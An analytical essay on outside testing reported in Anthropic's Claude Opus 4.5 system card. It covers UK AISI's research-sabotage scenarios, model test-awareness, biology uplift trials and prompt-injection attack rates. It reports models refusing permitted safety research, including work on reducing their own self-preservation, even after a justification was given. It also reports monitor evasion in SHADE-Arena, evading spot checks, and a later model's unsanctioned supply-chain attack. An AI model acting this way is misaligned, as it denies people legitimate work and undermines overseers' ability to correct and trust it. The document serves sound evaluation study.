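# External Pre-Deployment Testing in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 System Card (November 2025)

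## Who outside Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 before release?

Claude Opus 4.5 is a large language model that the American AI company Anthropic released on 24 November 2025. Anthropic published it with a system card, a document in which a developer describes a model's capabilities, its safety tests and the decision to release it. Developers write these documents about their own products, so it matters who did the testing. In the introduction to its *System Card* (2025), Anthropic says that it ran "the majority of evaluations" in-house and that third parties ran "a few".

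Two government bodies tested Claude Opus 4.5 before its public release, according to Section 7.5, a half-page section near the end of the system card. One was America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the other was Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). At least seven other outside parties contributed to the safety tests and are named across the sections on biology, nuclear risk and prompt injection. Some tested the model themselves, while others wrote tests that Anthropic ran on its own.

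### The two government institutes

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up after its 2023 executive order on AI. In August 2024, the institute signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda established a framework for the institute to access each company's major new models "prior to and following their public release", and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding.

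The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025 and changed its role. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) describes CAISI as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks", such as those involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The statement's examples do not include misalignment in American models, which is roughly the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. British testers examined Opus 4.5 for misalignment.

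UK AISI, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, had early access before its American counterpart did. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the company gave it a model for pre-deployment testing in June 2024, and the institute shared its results with the Americans. It was called the AI Safety Institute until ministers changed the name in February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would focus on weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The day before that announcement, the technology secretary and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025). Most of the memorandum concerns public services and economic growth, but one paragraph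 continues the company's research collaboration with the institute. The whole memorandum is voluntary and not legally binding.

The two institutes had worked together on an Anthropic model before. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes the separate but complementary tests they ran in autumn 2024 in four areas: biology, cyber, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. They gave Anthropic their findings before the release on 22 October and published their own technical report four weeks after it. The report included unfavorable results, such as the finding that both teams got around the safeguards they tested, either in most cases or routinely.

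By September 2025 the access had grown a good deal. In Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company described a move from initial consultations to ongoing testing at several stages of a model's development. It had given government testers:

- early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it uses to catch jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), along with the classifiers' live scores;
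- models with full protection, models with none, and "helpful-only" versions, from which Anthropic has removed the training that makes a model refuse;
- internal documents, including known vulnerabilities and the design of the safeguards.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) confirmed in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that it had received non-public tooling and details of the safeguards. Both accounts concern earlier work, mostly on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and Anthropic does not state in the Opus 4.5 card how much of this access the institutes had again. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), who did the testing, report in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* that UK AISI could read Opus 4.5's full chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

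Anthropic still decides whether outside testers get access to its models before release. According to a Financial Times report relayed in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), the company declined to let UK AISI test a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, before its release in September 2026.

### Writing a test, running it and judging the model

An outside party can write a test, run it on the model, or draw its own conclusion about the model from the results. It can do any one of these without the others. An example from the capability chapter of the card shows why running the test is worth separating out. FinanceAgent is a benchmark of junior financial analysts' work by a company called Vals AI. Vals AI ran it on Opus 4.5 and got 55.2%. Anthropic ran it with what it describes as the same settings and got 61.07%. No safety decision hung on those six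 points, and the card has no explanation for them, but they are a fair measure of how far a score can move when the same test changes hands. (The ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps a private set of reasoning puzzles, also scored the model itself.)

The table sorts the parties to the safety tests on this basis, following the card.

| Outside party | Subject | Who wrote the test | Who ran it | Whose conclusion is in the card |
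|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Misalignment, mainly research sabotage | UK AISI | UK AISI | UK AISI's own summary, with a comment by Anthropic |
| CAISI | Biological protocols and ideas for new biological threats | Not stated | CAISI, working with Anthropic | None for CAISI alone |
| US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) | Nuclear and radiological risk | Not stated | NNSA | None; Anthropic does not publish the results |
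| Unnamed bioengineering and biosecurity expert | Ideas and designs for biological weapons | No fixed test; conversations with the model | The expert, working with Anthropic | Anthropic's summary of the expert's report |
| Gray Swan | Prompt injection and jailbreaks | Gray Swan | Gray Swan for its benchmark; Anthropic for a second set of attacks | Anthropic's |
| SecureBio | Virology knowledge, evasion of DNA-order screening, creative biology | SecureBio | Anthropic | Anthropic's |
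| Deloitte | Virology uplift trial | Deloitte | Anthropic | Anthropic's |
| SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science | Long virology tasks for AI agents | The three firms with Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's |
| Faculty.ai | Computational biology of pathogens | Faculty.ai with Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's, after joint review of transcripts |

UK AISI is the only party that shows up in all three roles with its conclusions in its own words. Anthropic gave it a snapshot, a copy of the model saved at one point in training, for "open-ended testing, at their discretion", and printed the summary it sent back. (It found no research sabotage.)

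According to the system card, CAISI assessed whether the model could suggest accurate biological protocols and propose new ideas for threats, but the entry gives no further detail. The closest thing to a result is a sentence elsewhere in which Anthropic groups together red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model) by "various third parties". In Section 7.5, Anthropic also credits the two institutes jointly with work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) capabilities, cyber capabilities, safeguards and misalignment. The card's separate entries for the institutes cover only misalignment and biology, so it is unclear which of them tested cyber capabilities or safeguards, or how.

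NNSA, the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, has had a formal partnership with Anthropic since February 2024. Anthropic runs no nuclear or radiological tests itself and relies on the agency, which shares only high-level metrics and guidance to protect secret information. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes a classifier that came out of the partnership and now runs on Claude traffic. But the card's paragraph on NNSA describes the partnership in general and gives no date or snapshot for any test of Opus 4.5.

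Gray Swan, a security company, tested Claude Opus 4.5 and also supplied a tool that Anthropic used in its own testing. Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark tests for prompt injection, in which malicious instructions are hidden in material that a model handles for a user, such as a web page or an email. The company picked attacks from a public competition that had worked against several models, then measured how often they succeeded after one, ten and a hundred attempts. The tool Anthropic used, Shade, adapts its attacks to the target.

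The biology companies mostly wrote tests, and in some cases they also influenced what counted as a worrying score. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had measured how well human experts did on its virology questions, and Anthropic used their average score as its threshold. Faculty.ai's specialists read transcripts alongside Anthropic's staff. The consultancy Deloitte designed the virology uplift trial and its marking scheme. The trial compared how well PhD-level experts planned the reconstruction of a virus with and without the model's help. Anthropic set the thresholds in advance and ran the trial. Having outsiders write the tests makes it harder for a developer to set itself easy questions, but the developer still decides which snapshot to test, how much effort to put into getting the model's best performance, and how to interpret the score.

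Section 7.5 does not name Apollo Research, a private evaluator, or METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do autonomously. The contents list of Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from two months earlier, has entries for alignment testing by both UK AISI and Apollo Research. Of the two, only UK AISI has an entry in the alignment chapter for Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists METR alongside the two institutes as an outside evaluator the company has worked with.

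### How Anthropic decided to release the model

Anthropic judged all this evidence against its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which links a model's dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it must have. The safeguards come in tiers called AI Safety Levels. ASL-3 applies to models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use CBRN weapons. In the November 2025 version of the policy, two capability thresholds were relevant to ASL-4, the next tier up. A model reaches CBRN-4 if it can substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme, and AI R&D-4 if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.

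Most of the RSP tests are rule-outs, meaning that a low enough score shows that the model is below the threshold. A high score means only that the test can't rule out that the model has reached it.

According to Anthropic, its staff tested a series of snapshots during training, some of them helpful-only, as well as the final release candidate, and counted the highest score that any snapshot reached. The Frontier Red Team, which examines models for dangerous capabilities, reported its findings. Alignment Stress Testing, another Anthropic team, independently reviewed and criticised that report. The report and the critique went to the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive. Near the end, the company consulted outside experts, whom it does not name, about the final results. The Frontier Red Team then issued a final Capability Report, Alignment Stress Testing commented on it, and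 the officer and the chief executive ruled that Opus 4.5 had crossed neither threshold and could be released under ASL-3.

Third-party red-teaming and assessments were among the evidence Anthropic gathered during the process, and unnamed outside experts saw results before the decision. There is no record of what those experts advised, or of any case in which an outside finding changed the outcome. The system card describes no outside veto, and the 2024 American agreement provided only for access and feedback.

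This matters more because the decision was difficult. Anthropic concedes in the card that ruling out CBRN-4 was "less clear" than it would like. On AI R&D-4, the model scored at roughly the level where the benchmarks can no longer rule the threshold out, so Anthropic relied partly on a survey of 18 of its own employees, none of whom thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher. The tests for autonomous research were Anthropic's own, apart from a subset of a public coding benchmark, and autonomy is not among the four subjects that section 7.5 assigns to the institutes. The card therefore shows no outside testing for AI R&D-4.

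### The testing calendar

UK AISI began on Thursday 13 November 2025 and tested for 8 days. Anthropic released the model on Monday 24 November. If the 8 days were consecutive calendar days, testing ended on Thursday 20 November, leaving one working day before the release to act on the findings. The two sides may well have talked during testing, though. The institute's full report followed in April 2026.

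CAISI had a one-week window, including "at least 2–3 days" of red-teaming, and the unnamed expert had two days. The system card gives no dates for CAISI's window or Gray Swan's measurements. Anthropic says that red-teaming and uplift trials used an earlier, helpful-only snapshot because they take longer than automated tests. It judged that snapshot equivalent to the released model because the two performed about equally well on the automated tests.

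Anthropic promises in Section 7.5 that the two institutes "will also receive a minimally redacted copy of the capabilities report", presumably the Frontier Red Team's final report, on which the ruling was based. It does not say when. The future tense suggests that neither institute had the report on release day, and the sentence was still in the future tense after Anthropic's corrections of 5 December.

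## What did UK AISI find when it looked for misalignment?

UK AISI reported in section 6.13 of the system card that it found no case in which Claude Opus 4.5 sabotaged AI safety research. It tested an early snapshot, which it called Opus 4.5 Preview, and compared it with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In the statement, UK AISI calls its result "initial evidence" against a tendency to sabotage safety research. It also reports that the snapshot often refused to help with such research. The snapshot mentioned that it might be in a test about half as often as Sonnet 4.5 did, but it was slightly better at recognising tests when asked. Souly and colleagues describe the experiment in much more detail and add results for Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.

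Research sabotage here means that a model covertly does safety research badly while appearing to help. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, a blog post published two days after the release, gives examples such as weakening safety guardrails, slipping subtle bugs into oversight mechanisms and poisoning the training data of future models. A developer that missed the sabotage could rely on unsound safety work.

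### The simulated research lab

Opus 4.5 Preview played a research assistant working inside Anthropic in a simulated scenario. A second model, the evaluator, wrote the assistant's instructions, played the human researcher and made up the output of every tool the assistant used. UK AISI calls the model under test the target.

UK AISI built this on Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. A researcher using Petri describes a scenario in ordinary language, an evaluator model acts it out with the target model, and a third model scores the transcript. The institute found that the standard version often produced unconvincing scenarios, in which the evaluator invented suspiciously convenient tools, returned obviously fake results or behaved unlike a real user.

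UK AISI added its own scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and connects it to tools, to imitate Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The testers intercepted the requests that Claude Code sends to Anthropic and used them to work out which tools it has, how it makes requests and how it manages a long conversation. The scaffold gives the model being tested a fixed set of tools and a detailed system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), so the evaluator has less to improvise.

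Each scenario combines four factors.

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Research motivation | Safety-relevant, such as reducing self-preservation or mistaken whistleblowing, or changing a model's values; or general, such as improving maths or fixing tool-calling errors |
| Research activity | For example, writing synthetic training data, summarising training experiments, or choosing monitors for live traffic |
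| Replacement threat | The research will change or monitor the target itself, or a different model |
| Autonomy | The target works alone until it signals that it has finished, or it helps a user |

UK AISI made the safety motivations deliberately provocative and based them on the behavior of Sonnet 4.5 and an earlier checkpoint of the snapshot. In three of its five sets of scenarios, it also told the evaluator to "get the target model to sneakily sabotage the task".

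In one possible combination, a researcher asks the assistant for training data that will make a model less inclined to preserve itself, and the model due for retraining has the same name as the assistant. The assistant opens project files, which the evaluator generates during the test, and starts writing examples. It could do the job properly, refuse, or sabotage the work by writing examples too weak to change anything and presenting them as finished. An automated grader then checks the transcript against notes describing good work, poor work and sabotage in that scenario.

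### Rewinding a conversation

The evaluator can rewind the conversation to an earlier point and try something else. It often does this when the target refuses or says that the conversation looks like a test. A single run can therefore contain several branches, and the results depend on which branches the testers count.

If a target mentions a possible test in its first two branches but not its third, the rate is zero on the last branch, 100% if a mention on any branch counts, and 67% averaged over branches. Souly and colleagues use all three measures for different purposes. For sabotage, they count a flag on any branch, which is least likely to miss a case. Their main chart of how often targets mention a test uses the average over branches.

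Last-branch figures are lower because the evaluator tends to rewind when the target voices suspicion. UK AISI uses them to compare scaffolds, since they measure how well the evaluator can find a path on which the target voices no doubts. The testers note that the evaluator might only be finding a path on which it fails to notice the target's doubts, but they expect this effect to be minor with current models.

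### Sabotage flags and open refusals

The automated grader flagged a small share of runs as sabotage, but human reviewers judged these to be false positives. In most of them, the model made a sub-optimal choice and justified it reasonably. The testers' best guess is that the model occasionally misunderstood the scenario, although they can't completely rule out attempted sabotage.

Reviewers may not have checked every flag. Souly and colleagues write in the main text that manual review found all the flagged scenarios to be false positives, but in the caption to the chart of those flags, they write that reviewers looked at "a subset of flagged samples" and that all of those were false positives. The caption is more specific, so it is safer to assume that some flags went unchecked. The testers also had no confirmed case of sabotage to tune the grader on, so they could not measure from these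 runs how often it misses sabotage.

Refusals were much more common. Opus 4.5 Preview and Sonnet 4.5 frequently refused safety-relevant tasks but refused general tasks far less often. Opus 4.1 refused much less than either of them, and the testers did not see similar refusals from GPT-5. Refusals depended on the purpose of the research, and removing the threat of replacement did not change the overall refusal rate.

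The two models gave three main kinds of reason. Sometimes they objected to the aim of the research, arguing, for example, that self-preservation is valid in some circumstances or that a model should be able to report wrongdoing. When the research concerned their own training, they sometimes said that an AI system shouldn't take part without proper human approval. They also objected that some tasks were too broad, especially those that would directly change production models or training data. For these tasks, they sometimes offered recommendations but left the changes to people.

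Letting Opus 4.5 Preview reason before answering reduced its refusals somewhat. In its reasoning, it sometimes considered refusing, decided that it was overthinking the wider implications, and proceeded with the task. When it worked alone, it often called the tool that signals completion without attempting the task. The scaffold then sent automatic reminders to continue, and after two or three reminders the model sometimes reconsidered whether the task was harmful and complied.

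UK AISI's staff saw the same behaviour in their own work. One researcher was using Claude Code to edit transcripts so that models would say they were in real use even during a test. Sonnet 4.5 refused until the researcher wrote a page of questions and answers justifying the research, and Opus 4.5 Preview refused even then. The testers describe such incidents as rare.

An open refusal isn't sabotage, and a developer can see it and respond. But refusals leave less evidence about whether a model would sabotage a task, because a model that refuses the task has no chance to do it badly on purpose.

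### Could the model recognise a test?

A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. This was a concern with Sonnet 4.5 because Anthropic had reported that the model recognised many of its alignment tests and generally behaved unusually well after doing so (Transformer, *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*).

UK AISI first counted how often each model raised the possibility unprompted, in its reasoning or its output.

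| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 Preview | 12.7% | 17.1% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |

The count includes passing and hypothetical mentions, and suspicions of a social-engineering attack. Models often questioned whether the situation was real, carried on with the task, and later reasoned as if it were. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but UK AISI could not read its reasoning, so its count of zero is less informative.

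The testers then asked the Claude models directly to distinguish tests from real use. In one version, they showed a model two transcripts and asked which was more likely to come from a test. In another, they loaded a single transcript and asked whether it came from a test or from real use. The real transcripts came from UK AISI staff's own work with Claude Code. To make the comparison fair, the testers summarised the tasks in those transcripts and reran the tasks through their scaffold.

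On these ordinary tasks, most models did worse than chance at picking out the simulation from a pair. The best, Opus 4.5 Preview, was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even that may overstate its ability to spot a simulation, because all the real transcripts came from Sonnet 4.5, while each model judged simulated transcripts of its own. Opus 4.5 Preview may have picked up on a difference in style. On the sabotage scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 judged the new scaffold less test-like than plain Petri 74% of the time.

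All the models tested could tell the sabotage scenarios from real use when asked, often citing how sensitive and high-stakes the situation was. Anthropic reports UK AISI's finding that the snapshot was 2–3% more accurate than Sonnet 4.5 at recognising tests when prompted. Souly and colleagues' summary places this gain in the sabotage scenarios, but a chart caption places it in the ordinary tasks and describes the two models as comparable on sabotage. The gain is small either way. More importantly, the snapshot mentioned tests half as often as Sonnet 4.5 but was no worse at recognising them, so its silence is only weak evidence that it believed a scenario was real.

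UK AISI separates suspicion caused by the environment, such as a fake-looking tool result, from suspicion caused by the task itself. It considers the first mostly solved for current models and the second perhaps unavoidable. Suspicion caused by the task undermines a test less if the model meets the same tasks in real use, because it would be suspicious there too. This partly applies here, since Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) note that Anthropic already uses Claude models to write research code, generate training data and assess the alignment of other models. However, requests to weaken the model's own self-preservation are probably rare in that work.

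To measure how much awareness of being tested changes Opus 4.5's behaviour, Anthropic suppressed patterns inside the model that its researchers associate with being in a test, then reran several alignment tests. Results on Anthropic's own research-sabotage test did not change. In a broader audit, misaligned behaviour rose modestly, but suppressing random patterns had a similar, weaker effect. These results are somewhat reassuring, but Anthropic used its own scenarios, and no one reports having repeated the experiment on UK AISI's.

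### Does "none found" mean "low risk"?

Anthropic concludes in the card that the risk of high-stakes sabotage by Opus 4.5 "remains low", based on many internal tests as well as UK AISI's work. UK AISI makes a narrower claim, cautioning in the card that it tested a limited set of scenarios, that evaluation awareness complicates the validity of the results, and that it tested no route to harm other than sabotage of safety research.

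The number of scenarios matters because sabotage could be rare. One of Anthropic's own tests asked models to write a classifier for internal use, in a setting designed so that they would dislike its purpose. Opus 4.1 sabotaged the classifier 0.8% of the time, while Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 never did. A model with a 0.8% sabotage rate would get through 100 independent trials without sabotaging any about 45% of the time, and through 300 trials about 9% of the time. UK AISI found no sabotage by Opus 4.1 in its own scenarios. The two tests differ in too many ways for the results to conflict, but they show that a model that sabotages nothing in one set of tasks may still do so in another.

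The other routes to harm include planting flaws in ordinary code and skewing a company's decisions. UK AISI later saw broadly similar trouble in one of its own cyber tests, when a much later model, Claude Mythos 5, carried out an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (an attack through software that others depend on). UK AISI published an investigation into the cause in October 2026.

Souly and colleagues note that a model might sabotage research only when it is highly confident it won't be caught, or only after a trigger the testers did not try. The statement in the card does not mention this limitation, though UK AISI made a similar point in its November blog post. Adding more scenarios of the same kind would not solve this problem if the model can recognise them all. The testers propose putting much more effort into drawing out bad behaviour while keeping the scenarios realistic.

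There is some evidence that Opus 4.5 would have been bad at this kind of caution. In the SHADE-Arena test, experimenters tell a model to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor that can read its reasoning. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 succeeded 7.7% of the time, significantly better than earlier models but still low. In another test, the model had to misbehave so rarely that spot checks on 10% of its outputs would miss it. It failed at anything beyond a trivially small scale unless it could think in private, which let it succeed 63.3% of the time over 1,000 uses. Anthropic considers such private thinking unrealistic in current models because it can monitor their reasoning.

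Souly and colleagues describe no check of whether their method would have caught a model that was trying to commit sabotage. Anthropic ran such a check on its own audit in January 2026. Treutlein and colleagues trained three models to sabotage Anthropic but not to hide it, and a person working with an automated auditor identified all three without accusing two harmless models. This result supports the audit's ability to detect open sabotage, but the check did not cover concealed sabotage. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, its main disagreement with the company was also about the sensitivity of alignment testing.

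UK AISI's test was also less independent of Anthropic than its authorship suggests. Both Petri and the evaluator, Sonnet 4.5, came from Anthropic. UK AISI chose Sonnet 4.5 because it performed best in early trials, but it was also one of the models under test. UK AISI wrote the scenarios and its staff reviewed transcripts, so these ties don't mean that Anthropic influenced the result. However, the evaluator determines when to rewind and what a realistic scene looks like, and it may overlook the same things as closely related models. Anthropic accepts that using current AI systems as auditors puts "fundamental limits" on these tests. It later handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, saying it wanted others to see the results as neutral.

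### From the snapshot to the released model

UK AISI tested a snapshot of Opus 4.5 that the public never used. Its findings matched those from Anthropic's own tests of that snapshot. In the final model, Anthropic found somewhat fewer unnecessary refusals and somewhat more talk of being in a test, but no significant change in sabotage-related behaviour. Anthropic therefore expects UK AISI's main result, that it found no sabotage, to hold for the final model too (section 6.13).

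This is a reasonable argument, but it relies on Anthropic's tests to extend the findings from the snapshot to the released model. UK AISI used the released model in one comparison of scaffolds, when the snapshot was unavailable, and found the two versions very similar at recognising tests when asked. It does not report running the sabotage scenarios on the released model.

Both changes that Anthropic describes affect how to read the results. If the final model refuses less, it presumably attempts some tasks that the snapshot refused, and UK AISI didn't see how it handles them. The drop in how often the model mentions being tested also seems not to have lasted. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic says that removing training material resembling its tests lowered the rate in an early snapshot, but the rate rose during the rest of training and ended close to Sonnet 4.5's. Anthropic suspects that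 the rise came partly from teaching the model to think about the motives behind a user's prompt. UK AISI's figures of 12.7% and 17.1% are therefore probably too low for the model that Anthropic released.

### The April 2026 follow-up

UK AISI repeated the exercise on four later models: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and pre-release snapshots of Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. It published the results on 27 April 2026 in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*. The suite now had 297 scenarios, and the models worked through all of them alone.

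The testers again found no spontaneous sabotage. The automated grader flagged a few cases, which the testers reviewed by hand and attributed to grader errors. Refusals had almost disappeared in the two newest models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. A new test started each model partway through a sabotage attempt. Most of the models sometimes continued it, but Opus 4.7 never did. When asked, all four models could still reliably tell the scenarios from real use.

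## What does the card report on biological, nuclear and cyber risks?

Section 7.5 of the system card lists three subjects, besides misalignment, for testing by CAISI and UK AISI: CBRN capabilities, cyber capabilities and the ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic doesn't report either institute's conclusions on these three. The figures in the card come from other outside parties or Anthropic's own staff, and one figure is so close to a warning level that a second opinion would have been useful.

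### CAISI's biology testing

The entry on CAISI's week of biology testing is two sentences long and only describes the testing. Every other entry in the biology results also gives a threshold, or some substitute for one, and a finding.

The card comes closest to giving an external test result in its sentence on red-teaming by "various third parties", where Anthropic reports some increase in risk, "but not enough to require additional protections". Those parties presumably include CAISI and the unnamed biosecurity expert. The sentence merges their findings, so a reader can't tell whether CAISI was more or less worried than the expert. The judgment about protections appears to be Anthropic's.

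Anthropic may have had good reason to withhold details, since describing a credible biological threat could be dangerous. But it published the expert's overall judgment on much the same question, along with scores from several other biology tests, and a similar sentence about CAISI's work would have revealed no more than these did.

### The virology uplift trial

The trial that Deloitte designed gives an idea of how much a phrase like "some increase in risk" can cover. One group of experts planned the virus reconstruction with the model's help, while a control group had only the internet. Anthropic counted either of two results as an important signal of growing capability:

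- an average score in the assisted group more than twice the control group's;
- an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures, out of a possible 18, in the assisted group's plans.

A single critical failure would probably make a plan unworkable.

| Model | Average score with the model | Ratio to control group | Control group's score, implied | Critical failures with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
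| Opus 4.5 | 0.668 | 1.97 | 0.34 | 5.8 |
| Opus 4 | 0.498 | 1.82 | 0.27 | 8.36 |
| Sonnet 3.7 | 0.403 | 1.32 | 0.31 | 9.57 |
| Warning level | | above 2 | | below 4.5 |

Anthropic's text doesn't include the control groups' scores, but dividing each assisted score by its ratio to the control score gives them. For Opus 4.5, 0.668 divided by 1.97 is about 0.34. Doubling that would have required an assisted average of about 0.68, so the group was about 0.01 below the warning level. The text also doesn't give the number of participants. In a small trial, one or two better plans could have raised the average to the warning level. The failure count was further from its warning level, at 32% of the possible failures compared with a warning level of 25%.

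Participants had four days in the Opus 4.5 trial and two in the Opus 4 trial. The control group did better with more time, so Anthropic compares each assisted group with the control group from the same trial. This is fairer than dividing Opus 4.5's score by the older control score, which would give a ratio of about 2.4, well past the warning level, partly because of the two extra days.

The change still makes the two trials hard to compare. The gap between the assisted and control groups grew by nearly half, from about 0.22 to 0.33, but the ratio rose only from 1.82 to 1.97 because the control group also improved. Judged by the gap, the ratio understates the progress since Opus 4. The failure counts may overstate it, because Anthropic's account includes no control group for them, so the extra time could explain some of the drop from 8.36 to 5.8.

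Anthropic calls both warning levels "highly conservative" and cautions that being able to write a plan may be weak evidence of being able to carry it out in a laboratory. An average of 5.8 critical failures is a long way from a working plan, but it doesn't show how good the best plan was. Anthropic said it was asking more virologists for feedback on the trial and might revise the thresholds.

Readers can use these figures to debate whether 1.97 is reassuring, but they can't do the same for CAISI's testing because the sentence Anthropic published could describe a result just below a worrying level or far below it.

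### The expert's warning and the CBRN-4 decision

According to Anthropic, the unnamed biosecurity expert found that Opus 4.5, unlike earlier models, produced some creative and credible ideas for enhanced biological threats. It also made fewer critical errors under expert questioning. The expert's report was supposed to assess whether releasing the model would meaningfully help specialists develop new threats, but the card doesn't include that assessment. Anthropic called the results "a preliminary early warning sign" and planned further testing.

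CAISI's findings on the same question could have supported the expert's judgment or cast doubt on it.

The other biology results were mixed. Opus 4.5 averaged 47.7% on SecureBio's virology questions, compared with 22.1% for human experts, but Opus 4.1 had already scored 42.9%. Opus 4.5 scored 52.4% on SecureBio's creative biology questions, where biology PhDs averaged 14% on a subset, but Anthropic considers that test too hard to interpret to use as strong evidence for a rule-out. The model crossed the lower threshold on three of Faculty.ai's six computational tasks, the same three as earlier models. It did not reach the threshold on SecureBio's test of evading DNA-order screening.

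Published scores also let readers catch mistakes. Anthropic writes that Opus 4.5 beat Sonnet 4.5 on both of its long virology tasks, but it reports scores of 0.845 for Opus 4.5 and 0.89 for Sonnet 4.5 on the first task.

Anthropic concedes in the card that ruling out the CBRN-4 threshold was "less clear" than it would like, but also states that current models are "significantly far away" from that threshold. These statements are hard to reconcile, and the more cautious one fits the uplift trial and the expert's report better.

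Anthropic attributes much of the uncertainty to its limited understanding of the states that might seek such weapons, what they lack, and how a test score translates into real danger. Restricted access to information is part of the reason. A government body could probably learn more about these things than a private company. The card doesn't report whether CAISI gave a view on the threshold.

### Nuclear and chemical risks

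Anthropic says it does not publish the results of NNSA's nuclear and radiological evaluations. The company may have little detail to publish, because the agency's secrecy rules limit what Anthropic itself receives.

The card explains this omission better than CAISI's, because readers know that results exist and why they can't see them. Still, keeping methods and details secret doesn't obviously rule out publishing a one-line conclusion, such as whether NNSA thought Opus 4.5 was more capable than its predecessor. NNSA may consider even that sensitive, but Anthropic doesn't say so.

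The card gives chemical weapons less attention than biological or nuclear ones. Anthropic prioritizes biology, so it runs no chemical evaluations of its own under the RSP and instead monitors use of its models for chemical risks. It also says it relies on partners to assess chemical risk, but the card names no partner for this work and reports no results. The institutes' work on "CBRN capabilities" may have included chemistry, but the only such test with its own entry is CAISI's, which covered biology.

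### Cyber capabilities and safeguards

All the cyber results in the card are Anthropic's own. Its tests are mostly capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system or analyse a program to find hidden text. Anthropic developed some of them with expert partners it does not name. On Cybench, a public set of such challenges, Opus 4.5 solved 82% of the selected tasks on a single attempt, compared with 60% for Sonnet 4.5. The tests also included network challenges, which involve several connected machines and which Anthropic considers among the best indicators of catastrophic risk. Opus 4.5 was the first Claude model to solve one of these without help.

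Anthropic concluded that the model did not have catastrophically risky cyber capabilities. The RSP had no formal cyber threshold, because the company was unsure whether a single cyber-attack could cause damage on the scale the policy deals with. Even a troubling result from CAISI or UK AISI therefore could not have triggered one. Such a result would still have mattered, because AI had already been used to partly automate an espionage campaign, probably state-sponsored, which Anthropic says in the same chapter it had recently disrupted.

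The card includes no outside results on the ASL-3 safeguards either. It does not report whether the institutes got past them, how long that took, or whether Anthropic fixed anything as a result. The institutes' 2024 joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet did include such findings.

### Gray Swan's tests of prompt injection

Anthropic was much more open about prompt injection. Gray Swan ran its own Agent Red Teaming benchmark on the model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. The rates for Google's Gemini 3 Pro were 12.5%, 60.7% and 92%, according to a chart in Anthropic's launch post that the software developer Simon Willison transcribed. Opus 4.5 resisted attacks better than Gemini 3 Pro, but an attacker with a hundred attempts would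 still usually succeed.

Anthropic ran a separate set of tests with Shade, Gray Swan's adaptive attack tool. The results below are for models without additional safeguards.

| Model and mode | Coding, 1 attempt | Coding, within 200 | Computer use, 1 attempt | Computer use, within 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, extended thinking | 0.3% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Opus 4.5, standard | 0.7% | 17.5% | 0.71% | 28.6% |
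| Sonnet 4.5, extended thinking | 17.7% | 70.0% | 14.2% | 85.7% |
| Sonnet 4.5, standard | 29.9% | 87.5% | 28.4% | 85.7% |

The improvement over Sonnet 4.5 is probably too large to be an accident of the test. The zeros for computer use are less certain. Anthropic doesn't state how many scenarios it used, but the 200-attempt rates for computer use are all multiples of one-fourteenth, which suggests 14 scenarios or a small multiple of that. If there were 14, a model vulnerable in 19% of such scenarios would have about a 5% chance of showing no failures. Adding safeguards apparently raised Sonnet 4.5's rate from 85.7% to 92.9%, a difference of one scenario if there were 14.

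Despite their limits, these figures show how the rates change with more attempts, with extended thinking and, for computer use, with added safeguards. The card reports nothing comparable for the institutes' work on CBRN, cyber or safeguards.

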